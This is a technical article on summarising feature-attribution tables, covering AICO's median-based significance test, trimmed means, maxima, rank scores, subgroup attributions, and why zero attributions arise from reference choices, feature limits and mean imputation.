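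AICO tests whether a feature is significant by counting its positive effects. If the true median effect were zero, each effect would be as likely to be positive as negative, like a fair coin toss. AICO declares the feature significant if that many heads would be too unlikely. With ten examples and a permitted error rate of 5%, nine positive effects are enough, because a fair coin gives nine or more heads only 1.1% of the time. It gives eight or more 5.5% of the time, which is slightly too often. When the count is exactly eight, AICO therefore declares significance with a probability of 0.89, which brings the error rate to exactly 5%. Giesecke and colleagues suggest that analysts can report such borderline cases as equivocal instead of leaving them to chance.

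AICO sorts the effects to get a confidence interval for the median. With ten examples, the range from the second smallest to the second largest effect has a 97.9% probability of containing the true median. It misses only if at most one effect lies above the true median or at most one lies below it, and each of these has a probability of 1.1%. Both the test and the interval require independent examples. They assume nothing about the shape of the distribution except that the median is unique and there are no ties.

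### The 19-feature experiment

Giesecke and colleagues tried the method on artificial data, where they knew which features mattered. Twelve of the 19 features determined the outcome through this formula:

$$Y = 3 + 4x_1 + x_1x_2 + 3x_3^2 + 2x_4x_5 + 6x_6 + 2\sin x_7 + e^{x_8} + 5x_9 + 3x_{10} + 4x_{11} + 5x_{12} + \varepsilon$$

The last term is random noise with a variance of one. The other seven features had no influence. A neural network trained on about a million examples explained more than 99% of the variance in the outcome. In all ten repetitions, each with half a million test examples, AICO selected all twelve relevant features and no irrelevant ones.

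They also compared AICO with LOCO, CPT and HRT in 1,000 smaller repetitions, with 10,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. CPT and HRT compare the real feature with random substitutes that fit the remaining features. All four tests found the twelve relevant features in every repetition. At the 5% level, AICO selected irrelevant features in 1.7% of cases, compared with 5.1% for HRT, 6.4% for CPT and 10.3% for LOCO. AICO's rate can fall below 5% because masking an irrelevant feature usually improves a prediction slightly, which puts the true median below zero and makes a false alarm less likely.

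Two irrelevant features caused most of AICO's false alarms. Their correlation was 0.85, so replacing one with its average but not the other produced combinations that were rare in the network's training data. In a larger set of 2,000 repetitions, AICO selected each of the two about 6% of the time at the 5% level. Giesecke and colleagues then averaged three networks and replaced each continuous feature with a value predicted from the other features. After that, the two features together produced one false alarm in 2,000 repetitions.

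A second version of AICO masks all features and then restores one at a time. It never detected $x_4$ or $x_5$, which affect the outcome only through their product. When one is restored, the other is still fixed at its average of about zero, so the product stays near zero.

### Why a yes/no feature came first

AICO ranked the relevant features very differently than other methods did. The table shows AICO's top four features, with their median effects from one repetition. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values among the examples and measures how much the average loss rises.

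| Feature | Kind of values | Median effect | AICO rank | LOCO rank | Permutation rank | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_9$ | Yes/no | 25.0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| $x_6$ | Normal | 15.8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_{10}$ | Counts | 14.6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_{12}$ | Heavy-tailed | 12.9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The formula explains most of the disagreement over $x_9$ and $x_{12}$. Suppose the network has learned it exactly. Masking $x_{12}$ with its average of zero changes the prediction by $5x_{12}$, which raises the squared error by $25x_{12}^2$, apart from noise. The feature follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. Its variance is 5/3, so the mean increase is 25 × 5/3 ≈ 41.7. But the median of $x_{12}^2$ is only about 0.53, so the median increase is about 13. In roughly one example in ten, the increase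 is more than 100, and these examples pull up the mean.

The yes/no feature $x_9$ also has a coefficient of 5. Masking it swaps 0 for 1 or 1 for 0, which changes the prediction by 5 in every example. The squared error therefore rises by 25, apart from noise, and both the mean and the median effect are 25. $x_9$ ranks above $x_{12}$ by the median (25 versus 13) but below it by the mean (25 versus 41.7).

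Both orders are valid, because losing $x_9$ raises the error more on the typical example, while losing $x_{12}$ adds more squared error in total over all examples. A company whose costs are proportional to its squared errors should care about the total, and so about the mean.

The choice of reference matters as much as the median here. If the reference for $x_9$ were its average, 0.5, masking it would change the prediction by only 2.5, and the effect would be 2.5², or about 6. The next table shows where $x_9$ would rank under the formula if the other features kept their usual references.

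| Reference for $x_9$ | Effect | Rank by mean effect | Rank by median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite value | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 6.25 | 7 | 5 |

So $x_9$ ranks first only when the median is used together with the opposite value. If the median were used with the average instead, $x_9$ would be almost level with $x_1$, whose median effect was 6.2. Giesecke and colleagues advise against using averages for yes/no features, because no real example has a value of 0.5 and the average can lie too close to the actual values. They report that averages moderately lowered the scores of $x_9$ and $x_{10}$. For $x_9$, the formula implies a fourfold drop if the network's output at 0.5 is halfway between its outputs at 0 and 1.

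There is a good case for comparing a yes/no feature with its opposite value, but this favours yes/no features in a ranking. AICO compares $x_9$ with the far end of its range and $x_6$ with the middle. The two scores therefore measure somewhat different things, and no choice of summary statistic corrects for that.

### Credit-card defaults

Giesecke and colleagues also applied AICO to a model that predicts credit-card defaults from 23 features. The data cover 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese card issuer in 2005, and the test used 7,500 of them. At a 1% error rate, a feature counts as significant if its effect is positive for at least about 3,850 of those 7,500 customers, or just over 51%.

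Nine features passed the significance test. Six of them record whether the customer paid on time in each of the previous six months, and their median effects fell from 0.150 for the latest month to 0.030 for the earliest. Marital status and sex had median effects of 0.002 each, and age had one of 0.0004. A feature can be clearly significant and still matter very little, because the test checks whether masking it hurts more than half of the predictions, while the median measures how much masking hurts a typical one.

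The credit limit, education, and all the bill and payment amounts failed the test. Some of the amounts had clearly negative medians. The latest payment had a median effect of −0.012 (99% interval from −0.014 to −0.010), so for most customers the model would have done slightly better with the average payment than with their actual payment.

That doesn't prove the model would perform better without payment amounts. Suppose knowing a feature reduces the loss by 1 for the 20% of customers who are about to default and increases it by 0.01 for everyone else. The mean effect is +0.19, a large improvement, but the median is −0.01. We can't tell from the published medians whether payment amounts behave like this. The mean effect is therefore also useful for deciding which features to drop with AICO.

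### When most of a column is zero

If more than half of a column's entries are zero, its median is zero, however large the other entries are. Seven of feature C's ten entries are zero, so it ranks last by the median, even though it affects the prediction more than A or D wherever it has a recorded value.

This is a serious problem for attribution tables, where zeros are common. In LIME's text version, a word's median is zero unless the word has a weight in at least half of the documents, and few words do. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SHAP values often contain exact zeros, especially with tree-based models. In tables with thousands of rare features, nearly all the medians may be zero, so they can't be used to rank most of the features.

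This can also happen when the entries are not exactly zero. The rare yes/no feature from the previous section is "yes" in 1% of examples. In the other 99%, its attribution is only −0.01 times its coefficient, so its median absolute attribution is 1% of the coefficient's absolute value.

AICO avoids part of the problem by excluding examples in which the tested feature is missing. For a column like C, only the three rows with recorded values would remain, and their median absolute attribution is 0.9. This exclusion does not help when a feature is always recorded but rarely affects the prediction.

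Another remedy is to take the median of the non-zero entries and multiply it by their share. For C this gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which happens to equal its mean absolute attribution, while B stays at 0.1. Xiang and colleagues use this idea when they pool over repeated model fits. They refit the model on many random resamples of the data and add up each feature's absolute SHAP values within each fit. With $P_0$ for the share of fits in which the total is zero, $m$ for the median of the non-zero totals and $s$ for the standard deviation of all the totals, the score is

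$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

Features score highly when their attributions are large, rarely zero and stable from one fit to the next. But the median is taken over fits, not examples. Each fit's total is a sum of absolute values, so one extreme example can dominate it.

### Trimmed means and higher quantiles

A trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops the $k$ smallest and $k$ largest of $n$ values and averages the rest. Setting $k = 0$ gives the ordinary mean, and the largest possible $k$ gives a median (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025, *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*). In 1962, the statistician John Tukey proposed trimming for data with outliers. Stephen Stigler compared methods on real datasets in 1977 and found that dropping 10% at each end was often among the best. A later analysis supported this only in part, though trimming still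 did well.

A higher quantile is another option. For example, the 80th percentile of ten absolute values can be taken as the eighth smallest.

| Feature | Mean | 10% trimmed at each end | 20% trimmed at each end | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

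Dropping one value at each end removes B's outlier and keeps most of C's score, but dropping three at each end would reduce C's score to zero. The 80th percentile ranks C first, but only because C is non-zero in 30% of rows. If it were non-zero in 10%, its 80th percentile would be zero too.

Any of these scores that can withstand errors in the top 20% of a column will also miss a feature that matters in fewer than 20% of the examples. B's large entry, 4.1, might be a typing error or the one case in which B really decides the outcome, and someone has to look at the row to find out. If the entry is genuine, that row may be the most useful one in the table.

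With many rows, though, a little trimming can be enough. Oliveira and colleagues prove error bounds for a trimmed mean that drops about $\varepsilon n + \log(4/\alpha)$ values at each end, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of values that may be corrupt and $1-\alpha$ is the desired confidence. With 10,000 rows, 1% of them possibly corrupt, and 95% confidence, it drops 105 values at each end. A feature like C, with 3,000 non-zero entries, would lose little of its score. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) finds that a variant of the trimmed mean does as well as any method can on data with both extreme values and deliberate corruption.

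In practice, the analyst has to guess $\varepsilon$. Absolute attributions also usually have a long upper tail, so trimming equal numbers of values from both ends tends to lower the average score, most of all for features with a few very large values.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over retrained models with the mean in ordinary use, a 5% trimmed mean for moderate protection, and the median only if many models may be corrupt. They calculate that 5% trimming reduces efficiency by less than 1% for normally distributed scores. The same advice is reasonable for averaging over the rows of an attribution table if there are few zeros, but the efficiency figures don't apply to skewed columns.

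### Medians inside each attribution

Median-SHAP uses a median earlier, when computing each attribution. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues designed it for models that predict how long patients will survive (*Explainable AI for survival analysis*, 2022). It takes the median of the predictions over many reference patients, where ordinary SHAP takes the mean, and then applies Shapley's rule as usual. A patient's attributions add up to that patient's prediction minus the median prediction.

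The difference can be large because a few patients may have very long predicted survival times. Suppose the predictions for five reference patients are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 years, with a mean of 10 and a median of 3. For a new patient with a prediction of 5 years, ordinary SHAP values add up to −5, as if the outlook were poor, and median-SHAP values add up to +2. The median is also the prediction for an actual patient, whereas nobody in the group has a prediction of 10 years.

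Ter-Minassian and colleagues tested median-SHAP on data from 500 heart-attack patients and 198 breast-cancer patients. They trained a second model to classify patients by whether their predicted survival was above or below the median, and used that model's ordinary SHAP values as the standard. In each dataset, median-SHAP came closer to the standard than ordinary SHAP did for three of the four features listed. For age in the heart-attack data, the average difference from the standard was 1.87 with median-SHAP and 7.84 with ordinary SHAP. The test favours median-SHAP by design, because the second model splits the patients at the median.

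Median-SHAP produces one attribution per patient and feature, so these attributions still have to be pooled to get global scores. A single extreme patient can still distort the mean absolute attribution. The signed means also no longer have to be zero. If the reference patients are the ones explained, the features' signed means add up to the mean prediction minus the median prediction, which is 7 years in the example.

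## Maxima, ranges, votes and subgroup scores

Means and medians describe a whole column with one typical value, so they can hide a feature that matters a great deal to a few examples. Other statistics can bring such features out:

- The maximum is the largest absolute attribution in the column.
- The range is the largest attribution minus the smallest, with signs kept.
- The percentile range is the 95th percentile of the attributions minus the 5th.
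- The top-three share is the share of rows in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions. A top-one vote counts only the largest.
- Rank scores order the features within each row by absolute attribution, then average each feature's ranks.

The next table applies some of these to the ten-row example. Ten rows are too few for the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the fifth column drops the smallest and largest entries instead.

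| Feature | Mean absolute attribution | Maximum | Range | Range without the two end values | Top-one votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| B | 0.50 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| C | 0.27 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

B ranks first by the maximum and the range, but only because of row 1. When the end values are dropped, C ranks first. A ranks first by votes because it has the largest attribution in six rows, even though that attribution is only 0.3.

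D has a range of zero because it moves every prediction by the same amount. If the model is additive, the range is the same for any fixed reference, unlike the mean absolute attribution. The maximum and the range can grow but never shrink as rows are added, so comparing them makes sense only for features scored on the same rows.

The ranking depends heavily on the number of votes per row. With two votes per row, the totals are A 10, D 6, C 3 and B 1. With three, A and D tie at 10, B gets 7 and C comes last with 3. D ranks second or third in every row, so it is last with one vote per row and joint first with three.

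### Rare but decisive features

The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* suggests sorting by the maximum to find features with a high impact on individual people, because the default order puts less emphasis on "rare but high magnitude impacts".

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Quality Engineering in Manufacturing*, in *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021*, edited by Schäfer and Quint, gives an example of when this is useful. An imaginary factory takes two measurements of each product, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. A product has a 20% chance of failing the final inspection if its first measurement is below 0.8, and a 98% chance if its second is above 0.99.

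| Score | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Largest SHAP value towards failure | 0.71 | 7.59 |
| Range | 6.42 | 8.72 |

The average ranks the first measurement higher, but a rule based on it would scrap 80% of the products, most of them sound, while a rule based on the second would scrap 1%, nearly all of them defective.

The maximum in this table keeps the sign, which makes a large difference. The first measurement's lowest SHAP value is about −5.7 (the maximum minus the range), because a reading above 0.8 almost rules out a failure. Without signs, the two maxima would be 5.7 and 7.6. Keeping the sign suits a factory that acts only on predicted failures.

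The paper also tests these scores on a year of quality records from the German manufacturer SICK AG. A model used about 100 measurements from one production step to predict failures in the next. Two measurements looked especially useful, because products with values outside a certain interval had a very high failure rate. The maximum ranked these two first and second, while the average ranked one of them fourth and left the other out of the top ten.

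The researchers judged usefulness from plots of the same data, which contained few failures for one of the two measurements. The maximum also ranked a product identifier third, although the identifier is useless for predicting future failures. Because a single outlier can determine the maximum, the manufacturing paper suggests that a high quantile could replace it.

### Four rankings of the same model

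Okeson and colleagues compared feature rankings by mean absolute attribution, range, percentile range and top-three share for two models. One predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census. The other predicted a person's risk of dying, using NHANES, a health study that followed people over time.

In the Adult model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. A developer who notices such a jump can check whether those records are errors or real cases.

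Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution, with a score of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But working hours were among the top three features for 34% of people, and capital gain for only 20%.

In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count ranked high by percentile range. This suggests that the white count strongly affects predictions for a sizeable group of people, while the red count's large range may come from outliers.

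Okeson and colleagues acknowledge that the 5th and 95th percentiles and the three votes per row are arbitrary. Like a trimmed mean, the percentile range can miss rare effects. For example, it is zero for a feature with non-zero attributions in only 4% of rows.

### What seven developers did with the rankings

Okeson and colleagues interviewed seven of the ten developers from their earlier study to find out whether several rankings help people understand a model. Each interview lasted about an hour. The three developers who worked most with medical data saw the NHANES model, and the other four saw the Adult model.

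Each developer went through two notebooks. The first contained the usual ranking by mean absolute attribution and plots of the individual attributions. The second added the other three rankings, with a short note on what each could be used for. With each notebook, the developers described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside machine learning, and what they would do next to debug it.

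Five of the seven developers looked for features that ranked differently across the lists and tried to work out why. One had named capital gain as influential after seeing the first notebook, but concluded after comparing the rankings in the second that outliers had pushed up its mean. Three developers looked for features that ranked high on every list and felt more confident about those, and one of them singled out age.

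The top-three ranking led one developer to look more closely at diastolic blood pressure in the NHANES data. Some patients had values below 20, which the developer thought hardly realistic and attributed to missing or wrongly entered data. The first notebook had already included a plot of this feature.

The developers became less sure that they understood the model. One said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Another no longer knew which ranking to trust. The researchers had hoped to reduce confidence, because they consider the usual ranking too simple. The developers' most common concern was the time needed to compare several rankings, and one said people in industry might skip the extra work when they are busy.

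Seven people, most of them experienced SHAP users, are too few to show how common these reactions are. All of them saw the single ranking first, so some discoveries may have come from spending more time with the model. The second notebook also included notes on what to look for. The study did not measure whether their final answers were more accurate, so we can't tell whether their lower confidence reflected better judgement or confusion.

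### Ranks within rows

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) use a rank score to deal with rare features. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, then use its scores to train chatbots. The three researchers examine which of these choices a reward model memorises.

The researchers trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair of answers included in 20 of them. They measured the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice when the pair was in the training data and when it was not. The difference between these two probabilities is the pair's memorisation score. They then trained a small neural network to predict both probabilities and the score from features of the pairs, such as differences in length, and computed SHAP values for that network.

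They summarised each column of SHAP values by its mean absolute attribution, its direction and its harmonic mean rank. The direction is the correlation between a feature's SHAP values and the feature itself. They also reported a slope, which combines direction and size. The harmonic mean rank of feature $j$ is

$$\text{HMR}_j = \left(\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{r_{ij}}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the feature's rank in row $i$, with 1 for the largest absolute attribution. The sum covers only the $n_j$ rows in which the feature is active, meaning that the two answers differ on it. Lower scores indicate greater importance, and ranks near 1 affect the score most. A feature that ranks first in half the rows and hundredth in the other half has an ordinary mean rank of 50.5 but a harmonic mean rank of about 2.

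In the ten-row table, A ranks first in six rows and second in four, which gives it a harmonic mean rank of 1.25. C ranks first in all three rows where it has a recorded value, so it scores 1 and beats A. If the other seven rows counted too, C would score 2.1 and fall behind A.

The next table shows four features from PRISM, a dataset in which people compared answers from 21 language models. The scores describe how the features affect the reward model's performance on pairs in its training data.

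| Feature | Pairs in which it is active | Mean absolute attribution | Direction | Harmonic mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly the person preferred one answer | 100% | 0.35 | +0.98 | 1.51 |
| Answer fully complies with the request | 35% | 0.07 | +0.98 | 2.96 |
| Answer breaks the moderation policy | 0.57% | 0.00 | +0.99 | 2.83 |
| Answer is not in English | 1.23% | 0.00 | +0.24 | 43.78 |

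The last two features look equally unimportant by mean absolute attribution. But their harmonic mean ranks show that the moderation feature, unlike the language feature, is usually among the strongest when it is active. Verhoeven and colleagues call the mean absolute attribution inappropriate for rarely active features.

The harmonic mean rank has the opposite weakness. It puts the moderation feature slightly ahead of full compliance, although compliance is active in about 60 times as many pairs. Ranks also don't reflect the size of attributions, so a feature can come first in a row where every attribution is tiny. Both scores are therefore easier to interpret next to the share of rows where each feature is active.

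The study found three patterns:

- Reward models mostly memorised easy pairs, in which the person strongly preferred one answer.
- They memorised quirks of the datasets. In PRISM, these were the styles of the models that wrote the answers. In the other dataset, they were linked to a group of less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.
- On new pairs, they relied too much on simple signs of a good answer, such as length and compliance, and they memorised the exceptions.

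These conclusions don't depend on the rank score. When Verhoeven and colleagues grouped related features and summed their signed SHAP values within each row, the mean absolute attribution and the harmonic mean rank ranked the groups in almost the same order for memorisation. The SHAP values describe the small network rather than the reward model, and that network explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation scores in PRISM and 33% in the other dataset.

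### Scores for subgroups

Another approach is to score groups of rows separately. In the ten-row table, C has a mean absolute attribution of 0.9 in rows 2 to 4 and zero in the rest, so its overall score of 0.27 describes neither group.

The groups can come from a known variable, such as sex, or from the attributions themselves. SHAP can build them with a decision tree that splits the rows so that rows in the same group have similar SHAP values. With two groups in the Adult data, the tree separates people with low capital gains from those with high capital gains.

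*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduced Global Attribution Mapping, an early method for finding groups, to show how explanations differ across a population. The method takes absolute values and divides each row by its total, so that every row sums to one. It then measures how differently each pair of rows ranks the features, giving more weight to features with large shares in both rows. To form a preset number of groups, it picks actual rows as centres, assigns every other row to the nearest centre, and adjusts the centres until the groups stop changing. The result is one typical set of attributions for each group, and the group's size.

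Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which only feature A was informative for half the examples and only feature B for the other half. Using LIME weights for 2,000 examples, the method found groups of 953 and 1,047. A had 93% of the total in the first group's typical row, and B had 95% in the second's. Pooling all the rows would have given each feature about half the total, which is wrong for nearly every example. When they made A the informative feature for 75% of the examples, the method put 72% of them in A's group.

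But the groups depended on the attribution method. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference to the example, gave groups of 610 and 1,390 instead of equal halves, and the sizes varied greatly with the choice of reference. The evidence from users is mixed. In 94% of cases, online workers who saw the method's charts correctly picked out three noise features to remove. But 55 credit-modelling practitioners showed no clear preference between these explanations and the examples picked by LIME's selection method.

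Zeros can also hide differences between rows. One of the two distance measures that Ibrahim and colleagues propose penalizes each pair of features that two rows rank in opposite orders. The penalty is the product of both features' shares in both rows, so it is zero if any of those shares is zero. In the ten-row table, this measure gives a distance of zero between row 2, where C dominates, and row 5, where C is zero. The other measure, based on squared differences in rank, does separate them.

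Removing signs can also merge groups that get the same prediction for opposite reasons. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) keeps the signs and averages the SHAP values within each group. In its example, one class contained two groups, one with a positive first feature and a negative second feature, and the other with the signs reversed. Signed means can be informative here because each group differs from the reference data.

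### Recomputing attributions within a group

Grouping existing attributions does not settle what the examples should be compared with. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CohEx* that SHAP values and LIME weights often depend on data from outside the group. Two models that behave identically within a group can therefore get different scores for that group.

CohEx starts with randomly chosen centres and assigns each row to the nearest one by its feature values. It recomputes each row's attributions using only data from that row's group, then regroups the rows so that those in the same group have similar attributions. It repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving, then tries new starting points and keeps the best result.

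The table below shows results for a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. VINE groups rows by their attributions, and REPID splits them with a decision tree. The first column of numbers shows how much the groups' scores changed when Meng and colleagues altered the model outside each group. The second shows how similar the groups were when the researchers reran each method, where 100% means identical.

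| Method | Change in scores | Similarity of groups |
|---|---|---|
| VINE | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 2.53 | 100% |
| Grouping once, without recomputing | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.50 | 44% |

CohEx's scores depend much less on what the model does elsewhere, but its groups change a lot from run to run. An analyst should therefore repeat the procedure before naming a group or basing a decision on it. Recomputing the attributions in every round also makes the method slow for complex tasks such as image recognition.

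Whether a subgroup's scores should use data from outside the group depends on the question. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to its prediction for men, and one group contains only women. Sex has a negative attribution for every woman when she is compared with the whole population, but zero attribution when she is compared with other women. The first comparison shows what sets the group apart, and the second shows what distinguishes its members from each other. With marginal SHAP, the second comparison requires removing the signs before averaging, because signed values would cancel.

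Recomputing may matter less for other types of scores. *Regional Explanations* describes R-LOCO, which groups examples by their LOCO scores and averages the scores within each group. In its experiments, refitting the models within each group worked about as well as keeping the original ones, possibly because LOCO needs no reference values from other examples.

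## What a zero attribution can mean

In the ten-row table, feature C has seven zeros because its value is missing in those rows and the reference value takes its place. Zeros can also have other causes, and a pooled score treats them all alike. The invented house below has five zeros, each for a different reason. The attributions are SHAP values against one fixed reference house, and the explainer (the software that computes them) reports only the largest.

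| Feature | This house | Reference house | What the model does | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door colour | Green | White | Nothing | 0 |
| Size | 90 m² | 90 m² | Adds $2,000 per m² | 0 |
| Garden | Not recorded, filled in as 200 m² | 200 m², the average | Adds $50 per m² | 0 |
| Distance to station | 1.1 km | 1.0 km | Subtracts $5,000 per km | −$500, reported as 0 |
| Cellar | Yes | No | Adds $10,000 on dry ground, subtracts $10,000 where there is a flood risk | 0 |
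| Flood risk | Yes | No | Subtracts $20,000 without a cellar, $40,000 with one | −$30,000 |

Only the door colour is irrelevant to the model. Each cause has its own check:

- To find out whether the model ignores door colour, change the colour in many rows and see whether any prediction moves. A column of zeros is not proof, because a model can depend on a feature whose SHAP values are all zero.
- Size has no attribution because it equals the reference. Against a reference of 70 m², it would get +$40,000.
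- The garden also equals the reference, but nobody measured it. A new reference would give it a non-zero attribution too, so only the original records show that the value is missing.
- The distance to the station reappears if the explainer runs again without a limit on the number of features.
- The cellar's effects cancel. It adds $10,000 if it joins the reference house before the flood risk does, and subtracts $10,000 if it joins afterwards, so its average is zero. To detect this, add a cellar to the reference house, then remove the cellar from this house, and compare the two changes in price.

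### Black pixels

The problem with references is easy to see in image classifiers. One simple explanation method multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, this product is zero for every black pixel. The explanation will therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

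Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and each unit of brightness in one of the ball's pixels lowers the score for "black ball" by 3. The pixel is black, so its attribution is 0 × (−3) = 0. With a white reference, the same pixel gets (0 − 1) × (−3) = +3. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that multiplying by the input amounts to using black as the reference. In the gender example, men got an attribution of zero for the same reason when the data coded them as 0.

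Using zero as the reference has some justification. If a network has no additive constants and all its nonlinear functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces an output of zero, so a black image is neutral. Even with constants, the output is often close to zero. But a reference has to be a valid input, so the same number can mean either "no information" or a real measurement.

Leaving out the multiplication by the input makes dark areas visible again. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) proposes this for Rectified Gradient, a method that reduces noise in image explanations. However, a gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed. Smilkov and colleagues note that the product of gradient and input makes sense as a measure of contribution, as in a linear model.

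Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference from a chosen reference, so it also gives an attribution of zero to any pixel that has the same colour as the reference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but it gets an attribution of zero if the reference is also zero.

The article compares several other references for images:

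- The valid image furthest from the original avoids exact matches, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information.
- A blurred copy gives little weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- Random noise can match a pixel by chance. Averaging over many noise images makes this less of a problem.

Averaging over references makes zeros rarer but doesn't rule them out. In a linear model, averaging has the same effect as using the average reference value. The 90-square-metre house in the earlier example got zero for size because the reference houses, at 70, 90 and 110 square metres, also average 90.

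These zeros carry over into pooled scores. If a pixel is black in 95% of images and the reference is black, at least 95% of the pixel's attributions are zero, however much the model relies on the pixel being dark.

### Why AICO avoids the observed value

AICO, which scores a feature by the median change in loss when it masks the feature, prevents such matches for discrete features by using the most common training value other than the example's own. If $x$ is the observed value and $p(w)$ is the share of training examples with value $w$, the reference is

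$$v = \arg\max_{w \neq x} p(w)$$

Suppose 60% of homes are flats, 30% are terraced houses and 10% are detached houses. If AICO always used the most common type as the reference, masking the home type of a flat would change neither the value nor the loss, so at least 60% of the effects would be exactly zero. The significance test requires positive effects in more than half of the examples, so home type could never pass, even if it were the most useful feature in the model. AICO instead uses terraced houses as the reference for flats, and flats as the reference for the other two types.

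If the model stores home type as several yes/no columns, AICO changes them together so that the masked example still has a real type. Continuous features don't need such a rule, because a measured value rarely equals the training average exactly.

Zeros can still occur under this rule if the model makes the same prediction for flats and terraced houses, or if the two predictions are equally far from the correct answer on opposite sides. The computer may also round a tiny effect to zero. Giesecke and colleagues count these rounded effects as not positive, which makes the test slightly more conservative.

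Missing values would bring the exact matches back if an analyst filled the gaps with the training average, because AICO would then mask the feature with the same value and nothing would change. Partly for this reason, Giesecke and colleagues leave out an example when they test a feature it lacks, but keep it when they test its other features. They also argue that AICO can't restore a feature's true value if nobody recorded it. If the gaps are not random, leaving these examples out means that the score describes only the kind of example in which the feature tends to be recorded.

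### Explanations cut to a few features

Some software leaves features out of explanations by default. According to LIME's documentation, the default limit is ten features per prediction for tabular data and 100,000 for images, which is effectively no limit. Setting `feature_selection` to `'none'` keeps all features.

LIME lists only the selected features and their weights. The other features become zeros when someone enters the weights into an attribution table.

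When the limit is above six, LIME's automatic setting selects the features with the largest product of absolute weight and value. By default, LIME codes a feature as 1 if its value falls in the same range or category as the example's own, and as 0 otherwise. The example's own features are therefore all coded as 1, and the setting simply selects the largest absolute weights. If the user switches off the ranges, a numerical feature that LIME codes as 0 has a product of zero, so it is among the first that LIME drops.

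Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP, the part of the SHAP package that works with any model, also keeps at most ten features by default. Setting `l1_reg` to `num_features(...)`, with the total number of features in the brackets, keeps them all.

Earlier versions shortened explanations only if the software had tried less than 20% of the possible groups of features. It then used AIC, a statistical criterion that drops features if they improve the fit too little. With the default number of model runs, this started at 14 features:

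| Features | Possible groups | Default model runs | Share tried | Shortened before 0.47.0 | Shortened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,068 | All | No | No |
| 13 | 8,192 | 2,074 | 25% | No | Yes |
| 14 | 16,384 | 2,076 | 13% | Yes | Yes |

Two analysts can therefore get different zeros from the same model and data if they use different versions of the package.

When KernelSHAP drops features, the remaining attributions still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so together they include whatever the dropped features contributed. In the house example, flood risk would get −$30,500 instead of −$30,000.

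With 800 features and a limit of ten non-zero attributions per row, almost 99% of the table's entries are zero. At most 20 features can then have a non-zero median, because each needs a non-zero entry in at least half of the rows. If every row has exactly ten non-zero entries, such a limit is the likely cause.

### Missing values filled with the mean

Many models can't use an example with a missing value, so analysts fill the gaps, a step called imputation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, prove what happens when they fill them with the mean in a linear model with one feature:

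1. The analyst fills each gap in the training data with the mean of the recorded values, $\bar{x}$. The mean of the filled column is still $\bar{x}$.
2. A linear model fitted to these data has some slope $\beta'$. The SHAP value for a test example with value $z$ is $\beta'(z-\bar{x})$.
3. The analyst also fills gaps in the test data with $\bar{x}$. The SHAP value of a filled row is $\beta'(\bar{x}-\bar{x})=0$.
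4. The mean absolute attribution over all $m$ test rows is therefore

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{recorded}}|\beta'(z_j-\bar{x})|$$

The sum includes only rows with a recorded value, but the denominator counts every row. For example, a dataset might contain the houses of 70, 90 and 110 square metres and two more of unknown size. The model adds $2,000 per square metre, so the attributions are −$40,000, $0, +$40,000, $0 and $0. The mean absolute attribution is $16,000, compared with about $26,700 for the three houses of known size. Which figure to report depends on which rows should count, and the proof doesn't determine that.

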